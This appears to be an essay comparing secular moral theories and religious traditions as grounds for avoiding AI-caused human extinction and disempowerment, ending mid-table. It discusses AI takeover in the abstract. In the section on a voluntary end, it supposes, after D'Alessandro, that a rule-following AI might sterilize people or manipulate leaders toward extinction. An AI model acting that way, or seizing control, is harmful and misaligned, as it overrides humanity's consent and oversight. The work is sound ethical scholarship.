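The total view gives a reason to avoid disempowerment only when disempowerment would make the future worse. If an AI system took over and wasted the resources that could have supported trillions of happy lives, the loss would be about as bad as extinction. But if it kept humans comfortable and filled the galaxy with happy digital minds, a holder of the total view would have nothing to regret, and might even welcome the replacement of humans. Bostrom once considered an AI that could turn all human matter into whatever substance feels the most pleasure. D'Alessandro reports that Bostrom would rather set aside a small corner of the universe for people, even if that meant less total value. Bostrom admitted that this meant he did not always put morality first. People drawn to the total view may well share his preference, but they cannot derive it from that view.

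### The deaths of the living

On a person-affecting view, what matters is how life goes for people who exist or will exist whatever we do. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom want to go on living, so causing it would be wrong and preventing it would be worth a great deal. This argument doesn't require predicting the distant future or deciding whether it is good to create happy people.

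This makes the reason easy to share but also limits its strength. Parfit asked people to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. On a person-affecting view, the second war is worse mainly because it kills another 80 million or so people, a small addition to nearly eight billion deaths. On the total view, those last deaths matter far more than all the others because they end the human future. People who hold either view would agree to prevent both wars, but they might disagree about how much to spend on a shelter that could save only a few thousand people.

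Disempowerment is harder to object to on the person-affecting view. A takeover would harm people alive at the time by taking away their control over their own future. But it would also change who had children and when, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would exist only because of it. If their lives were worth living, a strict holder of the view could not say that the takeover had made them worse off. The view therefore gives a much stronger reason to prevent a takeover for the sake of people living now, and perhaps their children, than for the sake of people living in three hundred years.

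### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Shulman and Thornley argue that concern for people alive today already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They use the method that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

Their risk figures come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of disaster over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or roughly 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

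They then describe a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. American agencies value a life saved through small reductions in risk at about $7 million to $16.5 million. At the lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
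4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the analyst discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The package passes, and about $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and with a more typical value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

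The result depends almost entirely on the size of the reduction in risk, which they judged rather than measured. They claim that, of all the ways the world might be given present evidence, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their cautious figures, the package would not be worth its cost if the true reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points. A price derived from the extra wages that people demand for slightly dangerous jobs may also no longer make sense when most of humanity might die. The calculation is more useful for showing that the case for precaution does not need unusual values than for estimating what precaution is worth.

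It also supports fewer conclusions about AI than it first appears to. Shulman and Thornley itemize roughly $320 billion in costs, of which only about $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest is for defence against pandemics. They make a good case for funding research, but they do not estimate the losses from banning superintelligence, which could include new medicines and economic growth. They also count only deaths, so they leave out a takeover in which everyone survives. Ord's 10% estimate for AI, however, covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including some outcomes in which people survive. Treating all of it as a risk of death makes the 1% figure somewhat too high.

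Shulman and Thornley accept that longtermists would still want more. A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad might pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies where people would live permanently and train to restart civilization. It would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. It would also fund expensive AI and pandemic measures that fail the cost-benefit test, and might take the money from nuclear safety, because a nuclear war is much more likely to kill billions than to end humanity.

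They believe that voters would never accept such a policy, and that it would add little protection because the best precautions already pass the ordinary test and later ones tend to remove less risk. In their example, two independent precautions against engineered diseases would each halve a 1% risk. The first removes half a percentage point, but the second then removes only a quarter of a point.

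Their compromise counts citizens' moral commitments in the analysis to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. The proposal, which draws on work by Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein, would amount to an incompletely theorized agreement in which longtermists and people who care only about the living settle on a budget. It could also help countries reach an international agreement, because a $1 trillion precaution might be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for several countries sharing the cost.

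### Contractualism and the value of humanity

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' objections count, so a contractualist does not add up well-being across a population. Anyone an AI system might kill can reasonably reject a principle that lets developers impose that risk on them without their consent, at least if the risk is substantial.

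In 2017 Elizabeth Finneron-Burns used this theory to ask what would be wrong with human extinction. She considered four answers: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She concluded that only the last two count for a contractualist. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to reject anything, and the loss of civilization does not in itself give any individual a complaint. She found no obvious moral objection to everyone freely deciding not to have children.

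Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) challenged her assumption about people who might never exist in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. If merely possible people can have claims on us, a contractualist may object to their never being born. That would bring contractualism closer to the total view, but many contractualists reject the premise, so a drafter should not rely on it.

Contractualists have a better reason to oppose disempowerment. According to D'Alessandro, Scanlon counts the interests of people who will actually live in the future. These people could reasonably reject a principle that let an earlier generation permanently hand over control of the world, even if they owed their existence to that decision. They could not so easily reject a limited transfer of power that they were able to reverse.

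Johann Frick agrees with Finneron-Burns that preventing happy lives is not what makes extinction wrong, but he argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that we should therefore sustain it. Similarly, someone can value an ancient forest and want to preserve it without wanting as many forests as possible. On Frick's account, even a painless and voluntary end would destroy something valuable, although he does not claim that the duty to prevent it outweighs every other duty.

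*‘Humanity’*, an essay on the meaning of the word, notes that Frick gave no positive account of what the survival of humanity requires, and that people often speak of humanity as a kind of corporate body distinct from its members. This matters for disempowerment because humanity could survive under permanent guardianship if it is a species, but might not if it is a shared enterprise in which people govern themselves and argue about how to live.

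### Kantian respect for agency

Immanuel Kant held that people have dignity because they can set their own ends and act for reasons, and that nobody may treat them merely as a means. A developer who knowingly gambles with everyone's life for profit or glory treats the rest of humanity merely as a means. The argument also applies to disempowerment, perhaps better than to extinction. Kant called a government that treats its subjects as children, however kindly, the greatest despotism imaginable, and that description would fit a wise and generous AI ruler whom nobody could remove.

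Kant's strictest duties, such as the duty not to murder, allow no exceptions. But almost nobody building advanced AI intends to kill anyone, and a strict duty is hard to apply to a risk, as D'Alessandro explains. Nearly every act has some tiny chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all such acts would forbid almost everything. A ban that applies only above a certain probability needs a threshold, and any threshold will seem arbitrary. Two Kantians could therefore agree completely about dignity while one supports a training run that the other considers monstrous.

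There are two further exceptions. Respect for existing agents does not obviously require anyone to create new ones, and at least one philosopher has found support in Kant for the view that people should stop having children. And if an AI system were a rational agent, it would have dignity too, so a Kantian could not simply treat it as a tool to switch off. Bernard Williams gave another reason to side with humanity. He imagined fair-minded aliens who know us well and conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought we would be right to resist them, out of something like loyalty to our own kind, even if we could not refute them.

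### Projects that need successors

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), began with what living people already care about. He imagined learning that everyone on earth would die thirty days after one's own death, at the end of a normal lifespan. He also imagined a world in which nobody died early but everyone had become infertile. He thought that most people would lose heart in both cases. They would see little point in starting a cancer study that might take decades, restoring a cathedral or reforming a parliament. Even enjoying a novel might feel different if nobody would be left to read it later.

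If Scheffler is right, people have reason to protect later generations because much of what they value now depends on those generations existing. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad mostly because people die early. In the infertility case no one does, yet something still seems badly wrong. Scheffler's reason also applies to many kinds of disempowerment. A constitutional reformer needs successors who can govern, and the reform means little if machines will make all the decisions. The cancer researcher, though, might not mind if an AI system finished the work.

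The evidence is mostly what readers expect they would feel, and they may be wrong. The reason also weakens with distance, since few people lose heart because the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are of this partial kind, and will arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to switch eventually to favouring its end. If so, people who value humanity for its own projects and people who want the best outcome for the universe may agree now and disagree later.

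### Inheritance and freedom from domination

A conservative in the relevant sense wants to keep existing things of value, even when something slightly better could replace them. G. A. Cohen, a socialist who defended this attitude, thought a college should not destroy a good building to put up a slightly better one. Edmund Burke gave a related reason, describing society as a partnership among the living, the dead and those not yet born. On either account, the present generation has inherited things it may not throw away, most obviously humanity itself.

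Conservatives of this kind object to extinction whether or not it hurts anyone, and to some futures that others would count as survival. Mogensen explains that someone who values humanity as it is will probably not accept descendants with radically alien minds and bodies. Other conservatives care more about how the change comes about, and would accept even strange descendants if people had become strange for good reasons. Mogensen suggests that such hard cases are less likely in the near future. AI may bring them sooner, since a digital copy of a human mind would immediately present one.

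Republicans, in the philosophical sense, object to domination, which Philip Pettit describes as living under a power that can interfere with you at will. On this view, even a slave with a kind master is unfree. This gives the clearest case against permanent disempowerment, because a population that always depends on an AI system's goodwill is unfree, however well it lives. Republicans also have reason to oppose a developer that holds the power of life and death over everyone, but they have no special objection to a voluntary end to humanity, which would leave nobody to dominate. Their objection to domination may also count against some measures for avoiding catastrophe, since an international body with unchecked power to inspect and punish would dominate people too. Republicans would accept an international inspectorate only if those subject to it could hold it to account.

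### Ord's attempt to bring the reasons together

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gave an early list of separate reasons to prevent existential catastrophe. Billions of people alive in the **present** would die, and everything **future** generations might achieve would be lost. Ord added duties to the **past**, since earlier generations passed on projects and knowledge for others to continue. He also treated recklessness with humanity's survival as a failure of **civilizational virtue**, a lack of the prudence and patience we expect of a sensible person. Lastly, humans may have **cosmic significance** if they are the only beings in the universe capable of understanding it or acting morally.

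Ord's term "existential catastrophe" covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, so the list is also meant to apply to a world in which people survive without hope of recovery. The list shows that a person can reject the total view and still find extinction especially bad. But the reasons on it do not all rule out the same outcomes. An AI system that killed everyone could not bring them back, but it could preserve the cosmic significance that Ord had in mind if it understood the universe and acted well in it.

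In *Convergence on Existential Risk Policy*, Arthur (2023) asked which policies two groups with different values might both support. One group included Ord and Bostrom, and the other included critics who think their approach neglects marginalized people and other species.

### A painless, voluntary end

The claim that moral theories converge on the shared aim is most secure for a catastrophe that kills people against their will in the near future. The theories disagree about extinction that involves no killing and that everyone consents to. If everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a comfortable old age, a contractualist such as Finneron-Burns would have no obvious complaint, and most people with a person-affecting view would have little to object to. Frick, Cohen and an optimistic proponent of the total view would still object.

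D'Alessandro goes further and argues that some duties against harming people could favour extinction. He was asking whether AI systems would be safe if they followed deontological rules, which forbid or require certain kinds of acts whatever their overall consequences. Many deontologists think that reasons against harming people are much stronger than reasons to benefit them. Having a child causes someone to exist who will suffer as well as enjoy life. If causing harm is permissible only when the benefits are dramatically greater, then having children is wrong even if most lives are good, as long as they are not overwhelmingly good.

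An AI system that accepted this would not necessarily kill anyone. Most deontologists think each agent must avoid doing wrong itself, but does not have to do whatever it takes to stop others from doing wrong. But the system might expect people to use it to settle other planets and create vast numbers of new lives. To avoid taking part in that, it might sterilize people, or persuade enough leaders that humanity should come to an end. D'Alessandro says that people's agreement would not make such an end harmless, and compares it to suicides that result from mental illness or social pressure. He admits that it is hard to say where skilful persuasion becomes manipulation.

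Other deontologists, following John Taurek, deny that the number of victims matters in itself. Some of them would use a lottery weighted by group size to decide whether to save a smaller or a larger group. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between losing everyone and losing half the population, this lottery would give odds of only two to one against extinction.

These arguments are more alarming as instructions an AI system might follow than as predictions of what people would do. D'Alessandro expects most people who found that their favourite theory permitted extinction to count this against the theory, while an AI system might just follow it. A deontologist can therefore be a reliable party to the agreement. But the drafter should ask for more than a general duty to avoid harm, and should state whether the aim forbids an AI system from persuading humanity to choose extinction.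 Nearly all the theories discussed here can support that prohibition, because consent obtained by manipulation is not free.

| Theory | Reason for the aim | Strength | Covers disempowerment? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, and longtermism based on it | Extinction prevents an enormous number of good lives | Almost unlimited | Only if it makes the future worse | Future lives would be bad, or AI minds would be happier |
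| Person-affecting view | Billions of living people would die | Strong, and enough for many costly precautions | Yes for the living, weakly for later generations | A painless, voluntary end |
| Contractualism (Finneron-Burns) | People can reasonably reject being killed or traumatized | Strong against substantial risks imposed without consent | Yes, including people who will live later | A voluntary end, or a reversible transfer of power |
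| Final value of humanity (Frick) | Humanity is worth sustaining for its own sake | Serious, but other duties may outweigh it | Depends on what counts as humanity surviving | Unclear until "survival" has a definition |
| Kantian respect | Nobody may treat people merely as means | Near absolute against intentional killing, uncertain for risks | Yes, even under a kind ruler | A voluntary end, or small risks |
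| Dependence on successors (Scheffler) | Present projects need later generations | As strong as people's attachment to those projects | Mostly, where the project needs human control | The distant future, or projects that AI could finish |
| Conservatism | The living should preserve what they inherited | Strong, but not absolute | Yes, if it destroys valued ways of life | Gradual change that people have reason to accept |
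| Republicanism | Nobody should live at another's mercy | Very strong against domination | Yes, this is its main concern | A voluntary end, or power that people can control |
| Deontology with a strong bias against harm | Killing people harms them | Strong against killing, unreliable against extinction | Usually, if loss of control counts as harm | An end brought about by not having children |
| Deontology that ignores numbers (Taurek) | Each death is a harm to the person who dies | Weak when the choice is between larger and smaller disasters | Unclear | A lottery could favour the larger disaster |

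## Checking the reasons that religious and non-Western traditions can give

Most people belong to a religion, so an agreement that relied only on philosophers' theories would ignore the reasons that most of its parties have. A drafter can check a tradition in much the same way as a secular theory. But followers of a tradition often disagree about who may say what it teaches, whereas anyone may state the total view. A tradition's texts may also be so long and varied that a determined reader can find support for almost anything.

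### Who may speak, and what counts as evidence

The pope can at least settle what the Catholic Church officially teaches, but other traditions are harder to consult. Muslim jurists may reject one another's opinions, rabbis belong to rival movements, Hindus share no creed, and Confucians have no clergy. Many African communities passed on their beliefs orally, so the best-known written version may be the work of a single professor.

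The choice of whom to invite can also affect the answer. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a meeting in Washington of leaders of several faiths, computer scientists and policy specialists. It was convened by the traditional religions project of the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. This isn't improper, but leaders who accept such an invitation may be more worried about AI than those who decline. Governments are a bigger problem because, as Wong warned, they can appeal to local culture to protect themselves.

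Reading a wanted conclusion into a text is just as real a danger. In Genesis, God promises after the flood that water will never again destroy all life. An optimist can take this as a promise that humanity will survive, but a pessimist can point out that it mentions only water. In Revelation, the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish. Someone who has already decided what the Bible ought to teach about AI can quote whichever passage supports that view.

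The drafter should therefore start from an authoritative text or a scholar recognised within the tradition. The drafter should write out every step from the doctrine to the aim, so that a believer can point to any step she rejects, and record which members of the tradition disagree. If the text was written without AI or human extinction in mind, the argument is a reconstruction, and the drafter should label it as one and ask scholars of the tradition to correct it.

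### A Thomist argument against extinction

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener 2021) is the most careful argument from Christian premises. Riedener works from the thought of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who has probably influenced Catholic teaching more than any other philosopher. He considers only cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no other intelligence replaces it, and gives three reasons why this would be especially bad.

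The first reason comes from natural law. Aquinas believed that God's plan for each kind of creature shows in its natural inclinations, and that one human inclination is to have and raise children. He allowed individuals to remain celibate, because the duty to procreate belongs to humanity as a group. If humanity wiped itself out, it would fail in that duty and lose any chance to pursue the other purposes God gave it.

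Aquinas also considered pride the gravest sin. By pride he meant reaching for powers that belong to God, including the power to decide who lives and who dies. Riedener argues that if humanity died out because it lost control of its own inventions, it would have badly overestimated its mastery and made a decision about life and death on an enormous scale. If ten billion people at a time could otherwise live good lives for another billion years, extinction would prevent 100 million billion lives.

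The third reason is that humans are the only creatures with bodies that can know God, and in that sense God made them in his image. For Aquinas, a flourishing society therefore differs in kind from a single lizard enjoying the sun, and a universe without people would lack a sort of goodness that no number of lizards could replace. A utilitarian, by contrast, can conclude that the society merely contains much more of the same good.

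Nobody building AI intends to cause a catastrophe, and Aquinas held that intentions matter. According to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to him, a person may sometimes cause a harm that she foresees but does not intend, but only if the good she intends is in proportion to the harm and she has no safer way to achieve it. Riedener compares continuing to develop AI as we do now to speeding through a pedestrian crossing so as not to be late for a faculty meeting. He argues that Christians must support safety research and international cooperation, because these would reduce the risk while giving up little of what the technology promises. He regards this as a duty not to do wrong, so a Christian cannot fulfil it by giving more to the poor instead. The duty does not justify killing, lying or stealing, even to save humanity.

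The argument is weakest on probability. Aquinas wrote that consequences that follow an action only rarely and by accident make it neither better nor worse. Riedener says this cannot be right, since throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they hit somebody only 5% of the time. The correction is sensible, but a developer who thinks the chance of disaster is small could still quote Aquinas against the argument. It is also unclear who bears the burden. The duty belongs to humanity collectively, but a duty not to build AI recklessly falls most naturally on the people building it, and everyone else could claim to have fulfilled it already.

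Christians can accept the argument whether or not they take Aquinas literally. He condemned sex that could not lead to children, and many modern Christians do not, but people on both sides can agree that humanity should not end itself. But Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval sect, regarded having children as evil. Protestants may feel no loyalty to Aquinas, although Riedener expects the main ideas to appeal to them.

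He leaves permanent disempowerment aside and does not decide whether replacement by a better kind of mind would be a loss. A Catholic would look to the Vatican for an answer to either question.

### What the Vatican has published

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) is a note on AI issued by two of its departments with Pope Francis's approval. In a passage on weapons, it says that some AI researchers fear machines able to kill on their own could one day threaten "the survival of entire regions or even of humanity itself", and that this danger "demands serious attention". But the next paragraph calls the misuse of AI by malicious people "the more immediate and pressing concern". The note then calls on Catholics to take a clear stand against any technology that inherently threatens human life and dignity.

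On loss of control, the Vatican observes that humanity is increasingly giving machines control over the world's resources. It warns that people who treat AI as something greater than themselves are making an idol and will end up enslaved to their own creation. This warning is mainly about worship, so it applies more clearly to people who choose to obey an AI system than to people whom such a system has overpowered.

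The note gives Catholics a fairly definite answer about AI replacing humanity. It describes AI as a pale reflection of humanity and says that even a system that seemed truly intelligent would only perform functions. If so, a universe with brilliant machines but no people would contain nothing made in God's image, and Riedener's third reason would fully apply.

Most of the note concerns other subjects, with long passages on work, medicine, education, deepfakes, surveillance and the environment. It shows that the Church opposes human extinction, but far more of it covers what doctors and employers should not do.

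In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) on safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. According to a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, it has the full weight of Catholic social teaching, which the 2025 note lacked. Vish and Khan highlight the encyclical's call for "digital sobriety". Claiming the pope's authority for the shared aim would require a passage on human survival or control over the future. Concern for the human person is too general, because a Catholic could share it and still think that talk of extinction is a distraction.

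The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, is more specific. It opposes fully automated recursive self-improvement unless people can monitor and halt the systems. It also calls for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development, with shared ways to verify it, and warns that the survival of present and future generations is at stake.

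The declaration is not Catholic teaching, because the participants adopted it themselves, although the Vatican hosted the assembly and the pope's encyclical inspired it. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the participants included 30 Nobel laureates, about 20 leading AI researchers, former heads of state and religious leaders. The declaration is not mainly about AI escaping control, and someone worried only about nuclear war could have signed its closing sentence. Its opening list of dangers from AI includes less time for judgement in a nuclear crisis, mass unemployment, cyberattacks and false information, all of which can happen while people are still in charge.

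A speech at the signing more closely addressed the second half of the shared aim. Lubov (2026), in *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, reported that Cardinal Baldo Reina, the Vicar General of Rome, wanted decisions about "the future of peoples and generations yet to come" to stay under meaningful human control. A Catholic who agreed with him would object to permanent disempowerment even under a kind and competent machine. The speech doesn't bind other Catholics, but a drafter could ask them whether they accept its wording.

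### Islamic law and human stewardship

*Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Muslim jurists might judge AI. *Fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence. Classical scholars identified five things that the law exists to protect: religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. The paper also describes engineering as a form of *khilafa*, or stewardship, and quotes Muhammad's saying that everyone is a shepherd and responsible for a flock. It applies these ideas to facial recognition, medical diagnosis and social media.

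Applying this reasoning to extinction is a reconstruction, but it requires only a short inference. Extinction would destroy life and lineage directly and leave nobody to practise religion, use their intellect or own property. Jurists also hold that preventing harm takes precedence over securing benefits, so a developer could not justify a serious risk to everyone by pointing to the diseases its system might cure. The Qur'an compares killing one innocent person to killing all mankind, and tells believers not to throw themselves into destruction with their own hands.

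The same method leaves room for argument about which measures to take. When every option is harmful, jurists look for the lesser evil, and a government might claim that building a dangerous system is less evil than letting an enemy build it first. AbuTaleb and colleagues don't offer definitive rulings on every case. They warn people without the right training against drawing conclusions from their framework alone, so a drafter who wants an Islamic verdict on a training run will have to ask jurists.

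Stewardship gives a reason to oppose disempowerment too. In the Qur'an, God offers a trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains, which refuse it, and humans accept it. A steward who permanently handed that trust to a machine would seem to have abandoned it. This argument is also a reconstruction. The verse is about human responsibility before God, and a Muslim might think that people could keep that responsibility without governing themselves.

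Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, gives a Muslim reason for resisting AI that doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. He compares today's systems to the golden calf. People melted down their valuables to make an idol that seemed to low like a living animal, and developers have similarly melted down humanity's books and art to train machines that only appear to have minds. He thinks a good future is one in which people can refuse AI, individually and together, without suffering for it. That would rule out many forms of disempowerment. But he treats general machine intelligence as a fantasy, so he might see little point in a treaty to control it.

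Other Muslims take the danger more literally. Noordin and Zailan (2025) link the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and others to Islamic teaching on accountability. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* claims that scientists and technologists increasingly expect artificial creatures to replace the human race, and blames an old Christian idea for this.

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) takes the opposite view. It presents fear of powerful new beings as a mostly Western concern, in contrast to Islamic, African and Indigenous stories in which such beings live among humans for a time and then change or withdraw. One of its examples is the Dajjal, the false messiah who appears before the end of the world. This is an odd choice, because Muslims traditionally regard the Dajjal as a terrible trial and pray for protection from him. Campaigners can read alarm about AI into a tradition,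 and scholars who want the tradition to be relaxed about AI can read that into it just as easily.

### Jewish reasons

Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* quotes a joint statement by leaders who met in Rome, including Rabbi David Bashevkin and Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute. They based human dignity on the belief that God made people in his image, and they spoke of a responsibility to "steward our humanity and our world". The headline's demand for human control covers disempowerment, at least in spirit, but the appeals to dignity and stewardship are far from a position on extinction.

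Older Jewish texts supply what is missing. The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, warns witnesses in capital trials that whoever destroys one life destroys a whole world, though some manuscripts limit this to Jewish lives. In a commentary on Ecclesiastes, God shows Adam the trees of Eden and tells him not to ruin the world, because nobody will repair it after him. Deuteronomy requires anyone who builds a house to put a railing round the roof, so Jewish law already obliges builders to guard against accidents.

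A story in the Talmud bears on disempowerment. During a dispute over an oven, a voice from heaven supports Rabbi Eliezer, but Rabbi Joshua replies that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. If sages may overrule even a heavenly voice, they presumably should not leave the law to a machine just because it is wiser than they are. However, the story concerns rabbis deciding Jewish law, and applying it to humanity governing itself requires a further argument.

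The Talmud records that the schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for two and a half years over whether it would have been better if God had never created human beings. They voted that it would have been, but added that people, since they exist, should examine their conduct. A Jew can therefore regret that humanity exists and still have no permission to end it.

### Buddhist and Hindu reasons

These are reconstructions from scriptures, and a Buddhist or Hindu scholar might well prefer different ones.

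The first Buddhist precept forbids killing, which covers a developer who knowingly causes a massacre and probably one who is reckless about it. Buddhists also have a reason to avoid catastrophe because they value human birth. The Buddha compared the chance of being born human to the chance that a blind turtle, surfacing once a century, would put its neck through a yoke adrift on the ocean. Animals suffer but lack the understanding to seek awakening, and gods are usually too comfortable to seek it, so a human life offers the best opportunity for awakening. If humanity died out, beings would lose that opportunity, at least in this world.

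An objection to disempowerment is harder to derive from Buddhist teaching. The Buddha urged his followers to rely on themselves, but he was talking about their practice, not how they were governed. Buddhists have lived under many kings they did not choose. If an AI ruler left monasteries alone and treated everyone gently, a Buddhist might object less than a republican would. She would have more reason to object if it kept people happily distracted, because that would encourage the craving Buddhists hope to free themselves from.

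Hindu texts give reasons based on duty. An ancient Vedic text holds that a Brahmin is born with three debts. He repays the sages through study, the gods through sacrifice and his ancestors by having children. If there are no more children, the debt to the ancestors goes unpaid. In the Bhagavad Gita, the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to act for the sake of *lokasamgraha* (holding the world together), and says that the worlds would fall into ruin if he himself stopped acting. But the Jabala Upanishad lets a man renounce the world on the day he loses interest in it, even if he has no children.

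The Gita also teaches that it is better to perform one's own duty badly than somebody else's well. A Hindu could therefore object to a world in which machines perform every duty, even if they do it much better than people. But defenders of caste have used the same verse to argue that people should keep to the duties of their caste, and Hindu reformers have fought them over it. A drafter who quotes the verse may offend Hindus who oppose caste.

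### Confucian and African reasons

Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, said that having no descendants is the worst way to fail one's parents. If a whole generation left none, all its members would fail their parents in this way. He also argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that this feeling is the beginning of humaneness. The first reason concerns continuity between generations and the second concerns people now alive, so they resemble two of the secular theories that usually disagree.

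Xunzi, a later Confucian, wrote that Heaven has its seasons, Earth has its resources and humans have their government, and that this is how humans form a triad with the other two. Permanent disempowerment would take away the human part in that triad. Not every Confucian would reason this way. Confucians admire rule by the wise and virtuous, and people who accepted a sage as ruler might accept a machine that seemed like one. Against this, Confucius said that if he did not take part in a sacrifice himself, it was as if he had not sacrificed, and by the same reasoning a machine cannot honour someone's parents on her behalf.

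African relational thought starts from the idea that people become fully themselves through others. The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti summed it up as "I am because we are". In many African traditions, the community also includes ancestors and people not yet born. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wrote that one of the most important duties people owed their ancestors was to leave the land in good condition for posterity. Extinction would end all these relationships. Disempowerment would also damage them, since people who depend on a machine for everything have less to give one another.

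But Mbiti also claimed that time in traditional African thought has a long past, a present and almost no future, which would leave little room for concern about people living thousands of years from now. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye rejected this, pointing to how the Akan people speak of the future. Mbiti was an Anglican priest with a Cambridge doctorate, and it would be rash to treat either man's account as the view of a whole continent.

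### Doctrines that pull the other way

A believer might think that God would never let humanity die out, or that if he did, it would be for the best. She could then agree to the shared aim but see no reason to spend anything on it. Riedener answers that Christians believe God also governs the roads, yet they still stop at red lights and check their brakes. God has evidently allowed a great deal of misery, so it is hard to be sure he would prevent extinction. Dominic Roser suggests that Christianity permits people to give up some control. Riedener thinks this position is unstable, because faith must call either for full caution or for none. That seems too quick, since a Christian might take every ordinary precaution and still refuse to reorganise society around a remote danger. A drafter would need to know this before asking her for money.

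Some believers think that scripture foretells a violent end and look forward to what follows it. Riedener accepts that Revelation seems to describe people destroying one another, but insists that each generation must make sure it is not the one responsible. Muslims can give a similar reply from a saying attributed to Muhammad, that someone holding a palm shoot when the last hour comes should plant it if he can. In another, he tells a man to tie up his camel and then trust in God. One rabbi in the Talmud taught that the world would last six thousand years, which on the Jewish calendar leaves a little over two centuries. But another passage contains a curse on people who calculate the date of the end.

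Hindu and Buddhist accounts of cosmic cycles raise a different difficulty. According to the usual Hindu reckoning, the present age lasts 432,000 years and ends in destruction, after which the world begins again. On this view no extinction is final, which weakens the usual reason for treating it as uniquely bad. A Hindu can reply that only about five thousand years of the age have passed and that nobody has a duty to hurry it along. In an early Buddhist text, wickedness shortens human lives to ten years, until people hunt each other like animals for a week. A few hide in the forest, then come out, embrace and agree to stop killing, and their descendants flourish. People's conduct drives the cycle in this story, so it doesn't justify resignation.

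Non-attachment is more troubling, because a person who has given up clinging to life might not mind if everyone died. But the Buddha listed craving for non-existence, as well as craving for existence, among the causes of suffering. In a story from the Buddhist monastic code, some monks who had been meditating on the foulness of the body became so disgusted that they killed themselves or had others kill them. When the Buddha found out, he forbade monks to take human life or to encourage anyone to die. A monk who recommended human extinction as a release from suffering would seem to break that rule.

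In a harder passage of the Gita, Krishna tells Arjuna that the self cannot be killed and that he should therefore fight. A reckless AI developer might use this to justify risking people's lives. Gandhi read the battle as an allegory of the struggle within each person and took the book as a lesson in non-violence. Other Hindus read the battle as a real and just war, but even a just war would not excuse killing people on neither side.

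Concern for all sentient beings could also be a reason against preserving humanity, since people kill many billions of animals every year. Most Buddhists would answer that compassion for animals does not permit killing humans. In Mahayana Buddhism, a *bodhisattva* seeks awakening for the sake of all beings and vows to remain in the world as long as others suffer there. That vow is a reason to reform humanity and keep it in existence.

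The status of AI systems may cause more practical disagreement. The Vatican denies that machines have the inner life that gives people their dignity. The Dalai Lama, in conversations with scientists in the 1980s, did not rule out a stream of consciousness entering a computer. A Buddhist who took that possibility seriously could still oppose human extinction but might refuse to sign a text that treated every AI system as a mere tool.

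### Agreement on the aim and agreement on dignity

When religious leaders agree on a text about AI, it is usually about how people should treat one another. Representatives of 11 traditions met in Hiroshima in July 2024, and several of them signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* reported that the participants focused on ethics and peace rather than on any apocalyptic threat. The Call's principles are transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability and privacy. These don't ensure that people can switch an AI system off, and a system could satisfy all six for years before anyone discovered that they couldn't.

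All of these traditions give their followers reasons to oppose human extinction, and the reasons are strong when it involves killing. They give less support to the aim of avoiding disempowerment. Christians, Muslims and Jews can appeal to stewardship, and Confucians and many Africans can appeal to the part each person plays in a community, but Buddhists have less to appeal to. Outside Catholicism, most of these arguments are reconstructed from the traditions' teachings, and even the Vatican ranks the danger below ordinary human malice.

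The ideal of dignity also forbids things that would leave the shared aim untouched.

| Practice | Religious objection | Does the shared aim forbid it? |
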